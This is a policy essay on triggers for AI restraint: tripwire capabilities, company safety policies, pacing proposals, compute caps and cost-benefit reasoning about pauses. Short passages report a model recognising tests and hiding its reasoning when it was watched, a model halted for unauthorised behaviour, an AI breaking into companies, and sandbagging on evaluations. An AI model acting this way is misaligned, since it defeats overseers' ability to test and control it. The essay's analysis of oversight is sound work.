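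"Settling" could also mean that experts come to agree about the danger, but they are far from agreement. In a December 2024 survey that Hanania discusses in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument comes closest to requiring agreement, because it rules out burdensome restrictions based on beliefs that reasonable people reject. Ball's argument does not require agreement. Legislators can also act without a consensus if a measure makes sense at both ends of the range, as compulsory testing arguably does.

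To meet this objection, the technology mainly has to settle into a lasting form, so that legislators know what kind of system they are regulating, where its abilities come from and who controls it. Compute thresholds became outdated because they were set before any of this was settled. But only rules that depend on these details need to wait. Leicht thinks nobody knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively, yet he supports outside testing, reporting requirements and whistleblower protections, which work under almost any technical method. He also opposed a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws because governments might need to act urgently at any time.

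In his 2024 essay, Ball instead asked for evidence of danger, which can arrive while the technology is still changing, as it did for him when reasoning models appeared. A government in that position has good reason to act but can't yet write a rule that will last. If it waits until it can, a danger it already recognises may keep growing.

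## The case for fixing the trigger in advance

A government can decide now what it will do if an AI system gains a specified dangerous ability, and let development continue until one does. This avoids both having no rule and having one that soon becomes outdated.

People with very different expectations can accept a rule like this. Suppose the restraint would cost $100 billion if it began. A sceptic who sees a 5% chance that AI will gain the ability gives up $5 billion on average by agreeing to it. Someone who puts the chance at 60% gets protection in the cases that worry her. Both still have to agree that a system with the ability would be dangerous, and that they would recognise one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, hopes for a similar compromise over the automation of AI research, where people disagree about restraint partly because they disagree about how far automation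 can go.

A written trigger also binds people who ask for evidence. Ball asked for evidence in 2024 without saying what observation would satisfy him. A government that waits for evidence without saying what would be enough can always ask for more.

### How an if-then commitment works

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated protective measure if a stated trigger occurs. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the form that AI companies had begun to use: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if it needs time to arrange them. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

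The scheme has four parts. A *tripwire capability* is something dangerous that a model might be able to do. A test shows whether the model can do it. If it can, the developer must take a protective measure, and somebody has to verify that the developer ran the test honestly and took the measure. Karnofsky's sketch is mainly about tripwires and tests, and leaves enforcement and accountability aside.

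The measure has to be ready by the time the capability appears, so a developer that needs a year to secure its computers against foreign spies must start a year ahead, or else stop and wait. A promise to do this becomes hard to keep just when it matters, even if it was easy to make while the capability seemed far away.

Karnofsky proposes six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for systems that could guide a novice and one for systems that could greatly improve a state's weapons programme. Two more concern hacking, one concerns persuasion that changes far more minds per dollar than professional campaigners can, and the last concerns the ability to automate AI research.

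### One tripwire from start to finish

A system crosses the tripwire for novices if it can advise a novice as well as a human expert could, and if that advice would give the novice a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A novice here is someone with a college education and moderate time and money, but no relevant expertise. Karnofsky worries about this because very few people have the expertise today, and hardly any of them want to use it for killing. Such a system could give that expertise to people who do want to kill. Covid-19 cost the world trillions of dollars, which gives an idea of the possible damage.

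Researchers can test whether a model has crossed the tripwire by giving determined novices laboratory tasks that use a harmless microbe and are about as hard as making the weapon. The ideal test would have them make the weapon itself, but nobody can run that experiment. One group would have the model, basic equipment and ordinary reference works, and a control group would have everything except the model. If 20 out of 50 novices completed the tasks with the model and only 2 out of 50 without it, the model would probably have crossed the tripwire.

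Karnofsky calls a test like this a *limit eval*, meaning the hardest evaluation that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. Limit evals are slow and expensive, so developers start with cheaper tests, such as multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems. These are enough while models are weak, because a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. Once a model passes them, they can't settle the matter, since it may still be a poor adviser. Even a model that passes the limit eval might be little help to a real attacker, but developers would have no practical way to find out. Karnofsky thinks they should then act as though the danger is real.

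The developer now needs safeguards that reliably stop users from getting the dangerous advice, including users who try to trick the model with unusual prompts. It must also protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. If the developer cannot do both, it has to hold the model back. Ideally, an outside inspector would check the test results, try to defeat the safeguards and examine the security.

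This restraint can be temporary, because the danger also depends on society's defences. If DNA manufacturers screened their orders well enough, the same advice would do much less harm, and the developer could safely relax its protections.

### What makes a tripwire useful

Karnofsky looks for abilities that could appear fairly soon and could cause enormous damage by a plausible route, with a real possibility of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. Fraud is a poor candidate because banks would probably improve their defences after the early cases. He also wants each description to be specific enough to design a limit eval from. Finally, the protective measure should be difficult to provide, because if a simple filter would remove the danger, developers should install it now instead of promising it for later.

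Losses of that size are far below an existential catastrophe. The tripwire for AI research is the most relevant to such a catastrophe, because Karnofsky fears that automated research could quickly produce systems far beyond human ability. A system crosses this tripwire if it can do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at a similar cost, or if it makes AI improve dramatically faster than in 2022 to 2024. The protections on his list include security against well-resourced spies, international coordination, and a plan for detecting AI systems that secretly seek power.

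Karnofsky admits that the science behind such a plan is young. However much a company spends, it can't be sure of having a plan when the tripwire is crossed. A company that sincerely makes this promise may therefore have to stop at that point to keep it.

### What happened when companies met their triggers

Twelve companies had published safety policies by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that every policy in its original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the leading companies had largely set these thresholds themselves and were starting to approach them.

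Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at each level. In May 2025, after evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons, Anthropic released it with ASL-3 protections, which none of its earlier models had needed. The trigger therefore worked as Anthropic had promised, without stopping the release.

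Anthropic had also promised in 2023 that, by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define ASL-4 and tests to give early warning of it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force at the release had only general thresholds for ASL-4, without the detailed warning tests. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

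Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards in version 3.0 of the policy. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and it now relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar exception, which lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) paraphrases this as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." This paraphrase is harsher than the clause, which requires OpenAI to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe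 harm. However, OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

The same version of the framework defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If a model reached this level, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In the summer of 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was near this level, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. In September it named Astra its first Critical model and released it within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only selected testers can use the model's full abilities.

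Pausing training is expensive, so this was a stronger response than most sceptics of voluntary promises would have predicted. But the pause was short, and OpenAI decided when it had done enough. The restrictions on Astra limit what customers can do with its hacking skills but do little to stop Astra from using them on its own initiative. According to 80,000 Hours, testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe.

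Later in September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A list of dangerous abilities would not have caught this problem, because their concerns were about the model's behaviour rather than its abilities.

The exceptions for competition are the most serious weakness in this record. Suppose five companies each have an 80% chance of keeping a costly promise, whatever the others do. The chance that all five keep it is only 33%. If one lapse excuses the other four, the arrangement has a 67% chance of failing. A law could remove that excuse within one country. An agreement between the companies might also remove it, but Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that American antitrust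 law might prevent such an agreement.

### Amodei's speed limit

By autumn 2026 Amodei was asking for rules that would bind every frontier company. In his September essay, he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the safety of the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about how alignment succeeds and fails, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He had also become alarmed by how much AI was speeding up its own development, and by the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

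Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would admit *embedded evaluators*, independent experts with roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

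The evaluators supply the verification that Karnofsky left aside. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He writes that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). An outsider who tests only the finished model would miss most of these practices.

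Anthropic (2026) had already asked governments in June to require catastrophic-risk testing, outside evaluation and disclosure. Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further, with five principles for American legislation:

1. Companies must assess risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
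3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A significantly more capable model must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before anyone uses it to improve later frontier models.
5. A qualified agency sets capability thresholds, and no company may pass them without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

The fifth principle is the closest to a tripwire, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei gives no values for the thresholds. Without those values, a company cannot know what it has agreed to. He would let an agency set them, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body.

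The waiting period is easier to apply. It starts whenever a company has a significantly better model, without anyone first having to prove that the model is dangerous. During the wait, safety researchers can use the model, and people can study it before it influences its successors. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding.

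Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one its chief executive recommends for everybody. It also postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise.

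Some critics think Anthropic's CEO asks for far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar's reply: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Casar's bill does not make action conditional on a trigger.

### How much time a waiting period gains

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of Amodei's proposals a day after he published them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

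| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The calculation for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The delay is probably larger for the later milestone because AI systems would by then be doing most of the research. Each generation would have to wait before helping to develop the next, so the delays would add up. While people still do much of the research, they can continue without the newest model.

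Lifland estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the delay. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so they lose little time overall. The postponement can still be worthwhile for the security repairs.

These figures come from the group's forecasting model, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. They are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates. Even if the true delays were three times as long, the 60 to 90 day wait would gain about six months before full automation, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Lifland thinks the world needs many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

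In August the same group, the AI Futures Project, had suggested a much longer wait. Under one proposal in its *How to pace the US frontier*, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before companies used it to build its successors. The rule would also slow research very little if recursive self-improvement turned out to be weak, since older models would then be nearly as useful as new ones. Sceptics of an AI takeoff therefore have less reason to oppose this rule than to oppose a pause.

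### Computing power or capability

The AI Futures Project also disagrees with Amodei over what to limit. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on the computing power that companies use for research, while Lifland prefers the caps.

In its August proposal, the group suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on running finished models for outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A company that had been spending half its computing power on capabilities would have to cut that to a tenth. Companies would have to publish their safety research, because regulators would find it hard to tell apart from capabilities research. A company that secretly did capabilities work and labeled it safety would therefore have to share its discoveries with its rivals.

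Auditors can count computer use much more easily than they can judge danger. A cap on computer use also applies equally to every company, which makes it harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes. Amodei's thresholds require somebody to decide whether a model's safety has improved enough, and Lifland expects people to dispute such decisions whatever procedure the law prescribes.

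Companies could try to get around a cap, for instance by asking a customer to generate training data and send it back, so the group would forbid training on customer data or on AI-generated data from outside. Better methods would also make the remaining 5% more productive each year. The cap might be less severe than it sounds. ChinaTalk points out that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power. If every step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up 90% of its computing power falls behind by one step. That is reassuring for Americans who fear losing their lead over China, but it means a cap has to be very tight to gain much time.

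The group itself sees a more basic drawback in a constant cap, because it gains most of its time while systems are still fairly weak, but people need the time most when systems are strong and dangerous. In August, the group thought the ideal rule would directly limit the risk each company poses, as judged by independent assessors. That would give companies a reason to choose safer but less efficient designs. The group also warned that assessors might be wrong or give in to pressure from companies. By December, it no longer thought such a rule was the right way to slow AI for the time being.

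The group's preference for caps seems sensible while nobody can measure risk well. But a cap that starts later still needs a trigger, and somebody has to decide which observation that should be. The group's own estimates assumed that the limits would begin once AI could fully automate software engineering, which is a capability threshold.

### Preparing to act on a trigger

The Institute for Progress addresses an earlier stage of the problem, the automation of AI research. In its August 2026 assessment of the AI employees' open letter, it concluded that this automation is advancing quickly but that its effects on the speed of progress and on safety are poorly understood. The institute does not want to slow AI now. It defines pacing as an if-then rule. A careful analysis would first identify which kinds of automated research would be dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company passed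 a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as safety research, protection against cyberattacks and epidemics, or new uses for existing models. Under this rule, AI could still advance much faster than it does today.

In the meantime, the institute recommends 23 steps it considers low-regret because they cost little or bring other benefits even if the danger never appears. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, summarises them. Congress would give CAISI at least $84 million a year and require companies to report incidents. CAISI and the industry would develop technology for checking what AI chips are doing, and build a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. America and China could use such tools to check compliance with an agreement that neither would accept on trust. The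 institute also recommends tighter controls on chip exports, to lengthen the American lead and give the government more time.

Preparing in advance answers a practical objection to triggers. A government that sees the danger but has no inspectors, means of verification or agreement with its rivals can do little except impose a crude ban. The institute fears that reaction and cites the proposed halt to new data centres as an example. Many of the institute's proposed steps would also help people who want restraint today.

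However, the institute leaves the thresholds for later. Until somebody sets them, the policy is only preparation for a commitment. The steps are also in some tension, because export controls might persuade China that America is trying to win the race, which could make a joint agreement harder. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan accept the case for preparing despite considerable uncertainty about whether pacing will ever be necessary. That is reasonable if the preparations finish before the danger arrives, but otherwise they will be of little use.

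### Whether tests can find the danger

A trigger works only if somebody notices that a system has met it. A test can miss an ability because the testers used the model badly, or because customers later find a better way to use it. AI systems can also recognise tests, as Astra did about half the time. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when someone told it that people were reading.

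How much this matters depends on what the testers are looking for. Suppose a model would misbehave in one in ten situations that it takes to be real, and never in a test that it recognises. Twenty tests would have an 88% chance of revealing the problem if the model recognised none of them. If it recognised half, only ten tests would count, and the chance would fall to 65%. Running twenty more tests would restore the 88% chance if the model recognised half of all tests at random. More tests would not help if the situations that offered a chance to do serious harm looked so artificial that the model recognised every one.

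Tests of ability have a better remedy, because testers can often catch a model that deliberately performs below its ability (*sandbagging*) by training it further on the task and seeing whether its score suddenly jumps. The AI Futures Project suggests this for tests of AI research skills, together with automated checks for signs that a company trained its model to underperform. This works best when testers can score success objectively, which would be hard for an attempt to deceive a whole company.

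The remaining option is to treat an unclear result as though the model had met the trigger, as Karnofsky recommends for limit evals. This would give developers a reason to pay for better tests, but it would also cause more false alarms. As models improve, it could turn a capability trigger into a requirement that developers prove safety.

### Who measures, and who can change the rule

A company that measures its own model loses money if it finds a danger. Embedded evaluators reduce this conflict of interest, but they depend on the company for access. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators all the access that employees have, partly to protect their trade secrets. He also doubts that written risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He notes that Anthropic wrote a document to comply with California's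 SB 53 that is separate from its own scaling policy.

Amodei's banking precedent is only partly encouraging. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Besides access to the facts, evaluators inside AI companies would need either the power to stop a dangerous project or a regulator who acts on their reports.

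Government measurement has its own problems. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 uses hacking ability as its trigger and measures it with a classified test, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI* (2026). Secrecy makes it harder for companies to train their models for the test, but it prevents the public from checking whether a model has met the trigger. The order also lets the administration define which models are covered.

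Whoever sets a threshold may also move it. Karnofsky (2024) has a good reply to part of this objection. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* compares early commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases before it is perfect and then improves. Waiting for mature methods could take decades, so Karnofsky expects companies to commit early and revise their policies later. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise them and whether they eventually settle the open questions.

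That defence applies to a company that replaces a vague test with a better one. It is much less persuasive as a defence of Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause, because dropping a pledge does not make its test more accurate. Karnofsky's critics could ask that any looser threshold apply only to models whose training has not yet begun, and that someone outside the company have to approve it. A company could then still learn from experience, but it could not loosen the rule for a model that was about to break it.

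### Measuring self-improvement from outside

The trigger that matters most for existential risk may be the hardest to observe. Fist, Khan and colleagues point out that much of the best information about automated AI research stays inside AI companies. The public measurements also conflict with each other. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's benchmarks suggested a faster trend after its Mythos models, while independent figures from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

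Inside access helps outsiders estimate how much AI is speeding up a company's progress. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, which reported in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. The speedup is still difficult to estimate, because nobody can watch the same researchers do the same work without AI. A legislature would also have to choose a figure, because Karnofsky's tripwire requires a "dramatic" acceleration and people could reasonably disagree about whether a doubling is enough.

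Regulators can avoid some of these problems by observing simpler facts. To enforce a waiting period, an evaluator mainly needs to know when a model finished training and whether anyone has used it for research. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can materially speed up or automate AI development. Requiring a report is a modest response to such an important finding, but the government would at least learn that a company might be near the threshold.

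### Five kinds of trigger

Besides capability and speed, training compute could trigger restraint. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses it as a stand-in for the risk a system poses. An incident, such as an AI system attacking a real company, is much harder to dismiss than a test result, but waiting for one means acting only after something has gone wrong, and outsiders may learn of it late. After a newspaper's inquiry, Google disclosed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. A government could also begin restraint whenever a developer fails to show that its system is safe.

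| Trigger | What it observes | How it fails | Whether a system has met it, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether a model can do a specified dangerous task | Testers miss the ability, the model hides it, or the company moves the threshold | Yes. Claude Opus 4 led Anthropic to apply its ASL-3 protections in 2025, and Astra reached OpenAI's Critical hacking level in 2026. Both companies released the models with added safeguards |
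| Compute | How many operations a developer uses for training, or how much computing power it spends on research | Better methods achieve the same ability with less, or the company moves the work elsewhere | Yes for training. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model passed the European Union's threshold in 2024. The caps on research described here are still proposals |
| Speed | How much faster AI improves because AI helps to build it | Companies hold most of the evidence, and nobody can observe the same work without AI | Unclear. The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, but there is no agreed threshold |
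| Incident | A harmful or unauthorised act by an AI system | The harm has already happened, and the company may fail to notice or disclose it | Yes, if breaking into a company's computers counts. KTVU lists cases involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google |
| Failure to show safety | Whether the developer can demonstrate that its system is safe enough | A weak report satisfies the regulator, or the required proof is impossible and the rule becomes a ban | Yes, on 80,000 Hours' account of Astra, whose testers could not tell whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway |

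## How much evidence is enough

Whoever sets a trigger has to decide how strong the evidence must be before restraint begins. Economists usually compare the harm a measure prevents, on average, with its cost. This gives each measure a definite threshold, but people disagree about the numbers behind it and about whether there is time to wait for better ones.

### The break-even rule

Restraint is worthwhile if

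p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of disaster without restraint, r is the share of p that restraint removes, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the cost of restraint.

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, and has probability p without a pause. If a pause costs $0.5 trillion and removes 20% of the risk, it saves p × $20 trillion on average and breaks even when p is 2.5%. If developers could easily evade the pause and it removed only 2% of the risk, it would break even when p is 25%. Two legislators who both put p at 10% could vote differently because one expects more evasion.

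Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece from August 2026, argues that r would be small. There were five recognised nuclear powers when countries ratified the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and four more countries have built the bomb since. The piece mainly credits American protection, rather than the treaty, for the allies that didn't build one. The record is still better than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. But an AI treaty might have to work better, because one developer with an uncontrollable system could cause a catastrophe.

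More than two dozen researchers think r could be large. In October 2026 they proposed a "hardwired pause", which would stop the production of chips that can train new frontier models and replace them with chips that can only run existing ones. Some of them explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that anyone evading the pause would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to pass this off as ordinary commercial use. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. The researchers admit that the length of the pause would depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient, because an evader using better methods would need fewer chips.

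Their plan would also keep C down, because existing models would stay in use. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed a pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* makes a similar case for that pause, arguing that present models could drive years of innovation and growth if companies built enough data centres to run them.

Under this rule, each measure has its own threshold. A reporting law that cost $5 billion and removed 2% of the risk would break even at a p of 0.25%, a hundredth of the threshold for the leaky pause. But r can be negative, as it would be if a careful country stopped alone and a careless one took the lead. In that case no value of p would justify the measure, and a higher p would make it worse.

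### When the loss has no limit

$100 trillion is far too low a figure for human extinction. At $1 million a life, much less than American regulators use when they judge safety rules, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. The pause that removes 20% of the risk would then break even at a p of about 0.03%, though somebody who believed the 0.01% that Ball made up in his debate with Tegmark would still reject it.

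Some people also count everyone who might live in the future, which leaves L with no obvious limit. As L grows, the break-even p falls towards zero. If L were infinite, any p above zero would justify any finite cost. Evidence would no longer matter, because hardly any observation can reduce a probability to exactly zero.

Critics call this kind of reasoning *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment that Yudkowsky devised and Bostrom retold in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer until even a minute chance of getting the reward makes handing over the wallet the better bet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation, because anybody could exploit Pascal by naming a large enough number.

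The objection is a good one against arguments that rely on infinite losses. If both choices carry such losses, the rule gives no answer, just like maximin. But advocates of restraint don't need infinite losses. Homeowners reasonably insure against fire although only a few homes in a thousand burn each year. The case for restraint resembles insurance if p is a few per cent and Pascal's mugging if p is one in a trillion, so the evidence about p matters.

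### What waiting is worth

The break-even rule assumes that people must decide once, based on what they know today. If they will know more next year, waiting to decide may be better even when restraint passes the test now.

The *option value of waiting* is what people gain by delaying a costly, hard-to-reverse decision until they know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out this idea in 1974 for environmental decisions such as whether to dam a canyon. People who wait can still build the dam later, but once they build it they cannot get the canyon back. The dam's average profit should therefore be large enough to make up for the lost chance to decide later with better information. Claude Henry reached the same conclusion independently in the same year.

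Both sides of the AI dispute can use this result. Someone who fears lock-in will compare the dam to a strict law, while someone who fears a runaway system will compare it to deploying such a system. The prospect of learning can weaken the case for caution today. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that it has two opposing effects when people decide how much of a possibly harmful product to consume. Early caution keeps more choices open, but better knowledge later will also let people respond more effectively, which makes some early caution unnecessary. Which effect is larger depends on how people feel about risk.

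A small example shows what matters most for AI. In it, restraint means losing 10 but fully averts a loss of 1,000. There is a 5% chance that the danger is real. Waiting one period reveals whether it is, but if it is, there is a probability s that disaster strikes before the period ends.

| Decision | Cost if the danger is imaginary (95%) | Cost if the danger is real (5%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
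| Restrain now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never restrain | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Wait, then restrain if the danger is real | 0 | 1,000 with probability s, otherwise 10 | 49.5s + 0.5 |

Restraining now is much better than never restraining. But if s is zero, waiting loses only 0.5 on average, because society restrains only when it needs to. The average loss from waiting is 49.5s + 0.5, so waiting remains the better choice until s reaches about 19%, where that loss equals the 10 lost by restraining now.

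The dispute therefore depends largely on s. Two people who agree that the danger is 5% likely and agree on every cost will choose differently if one puts s at 5% and the other at 50%. Their values for s will reflect whether they expect smaller disasters or clear warnings before a catastrophe.

The limit of 19% also depends on the other numbers. If the danger is 2% likely, waiting is better for any s below about 49%. If it is 20% likely, s must be below 4% for waiting to be better. The size of the loss matters even more. If the danger is 5% likely, as before, but the loss is 100,000 instead of 1,000, s must be below about 0.2%. People concerned about extinction therefore have reason to reject waiting even if they think a sudden disaster is very unlikely, while people concerned about a large but ordinary accident can reasonably accept a much higher chance of one.

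The example favors waiting because it assumes that waiting will reveal the truth. Suppose the chance of this is only even, and society restrains anyway if it has learned nothing by the end of the period. The limit on s then falls from 19% to just under 10%. If waiting reveals the truth only one time in ten, the limit is about 2%. Someone who agrees with Irving that the basic questions will stay open until it is too late has little reason to wait for answers.

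The period must also include the *response lag*, the time from noticing a danger to having an enforced measure against it. Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, warns that legislation might take another 24 months after a model crosses a tripwire. If s must stay below 19% over those two years and the risk is spread evenly, the chance of disaster, assuming the danger is real, can be no more than about 10% a year. A government that could respond in six months could tolerate a much higher annual rate.

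Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a more gradual choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, many industries can adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may prove dangerous, and society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first, then faster as people become more confident that it is safe. If the possible damage grows with the productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly, because society would lose more if it depended on the technology when the danger appeared. Without regulation, companies adopt it too fast because other people bear part of the damage.

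This is a sensible compromise for dangers that come from widespread use, such as fraud or failures in banking software. A regulator could allow AI in advertising years before allowing it in power stations. The compromise helps much less against a system that escapes from the laboratory before any industry has adopted it. Society in Acemoglu and Lensman's model can also learn from a disaster and carry on, so the model does not cover existential catastrophe.

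### Whether restraint can be undone

Instead of paying the full 10 now or doing nothing, society may be able to pause for one period at a cost of 1, find out in the meantime whether the danger is real, and pay the remaining 9 only if it is. That would cost 1.45 on average. Waiting without any restraint would then be better only if s is below about 2%.

A temporary pause is therefore attractive if people can learn as much during it as they would have otherwise, and if it ends when the danger proves imaginary. Ball doubts that people could learn as much, because he thinks researchers must build large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. If he is right, a pause on building mostly postpones the decision.

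The second condition is equally important, because even a small risk of a permanent halt can cancel the advantage of a temporary pause that does little harm. If the pause has a one in twenty chance of never ending even when the danger is imaginary, and the lost benefits are worth 200, the average loss from pausing rises from 1.45 to nearly 11. Waiting then becomes the better choice for any s up to about 21%.

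Katja Grace, who has run several large surveys of AI researchers, considers that risk low in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She compares people who worry about it to a man on fire who refuses to be put out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, and that the stakes of regulating too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little.

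Three weeks later, a pseudonymous writer on the same forum, LessWrong, argued the opposite in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026). wolajacy attributes AI progress to a steady, decades-long fall in the cost of computing and to a rapid increase in investment, which depends on market sentiment. wolajacy argues that a pause would break the momentum of investment, which would be hard to regain, and expects an *AI winter*, a long period with little funding, to follow. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

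The argument about investment is plausible for the years just after a pause, but it doesn't show that the halt would be permanent. AI winters began in the 1970s and the late 1980s, and both ended. Computing would also keep getting cheaper, as wolajacy accepts. If its price halved every two years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $300 million in ten years, which far more companies could afford. Grace therefore has the stronger position on whether development would ever restart. wolajacy makes a better case that a pause meant to last two years might delay development by ten.

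The design of the pause matters too. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers behind the hardwired pause, describes it as a "temporary but durable" stop of perhaps ten years. It would be durable because it gets rid of the chips that could train new models. This makes cheating difficult, which raises r, but it would also slow an honest restart if the danger turned out to be imaginary. A pause that a government could lift overnight would be easier to correct, but also easier to break. The researchers suggest keeping some training chips in scientific preserves under international control, which would ease this trade-off somewhat.

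### Whose losses count

Even people who agree about p, r and s may set different thresholds because they value different things. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* shows the effect of caring about one's own survival rather than humanity's. Suppose the danger of deploying a superintelligent system falls by 10% a year as safety research advances, while humanity faces another extinction risk of 0.1% a year. Each year of waiting makes deployment safer but adds to the chance of dying before it happens.

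If the aim is to maximise the chance of reaching the time after a successful deployment, the best moment to stop waiting comes when the deployment risk has fallen to

background risk ÷ (background risk + rate of safety progress)

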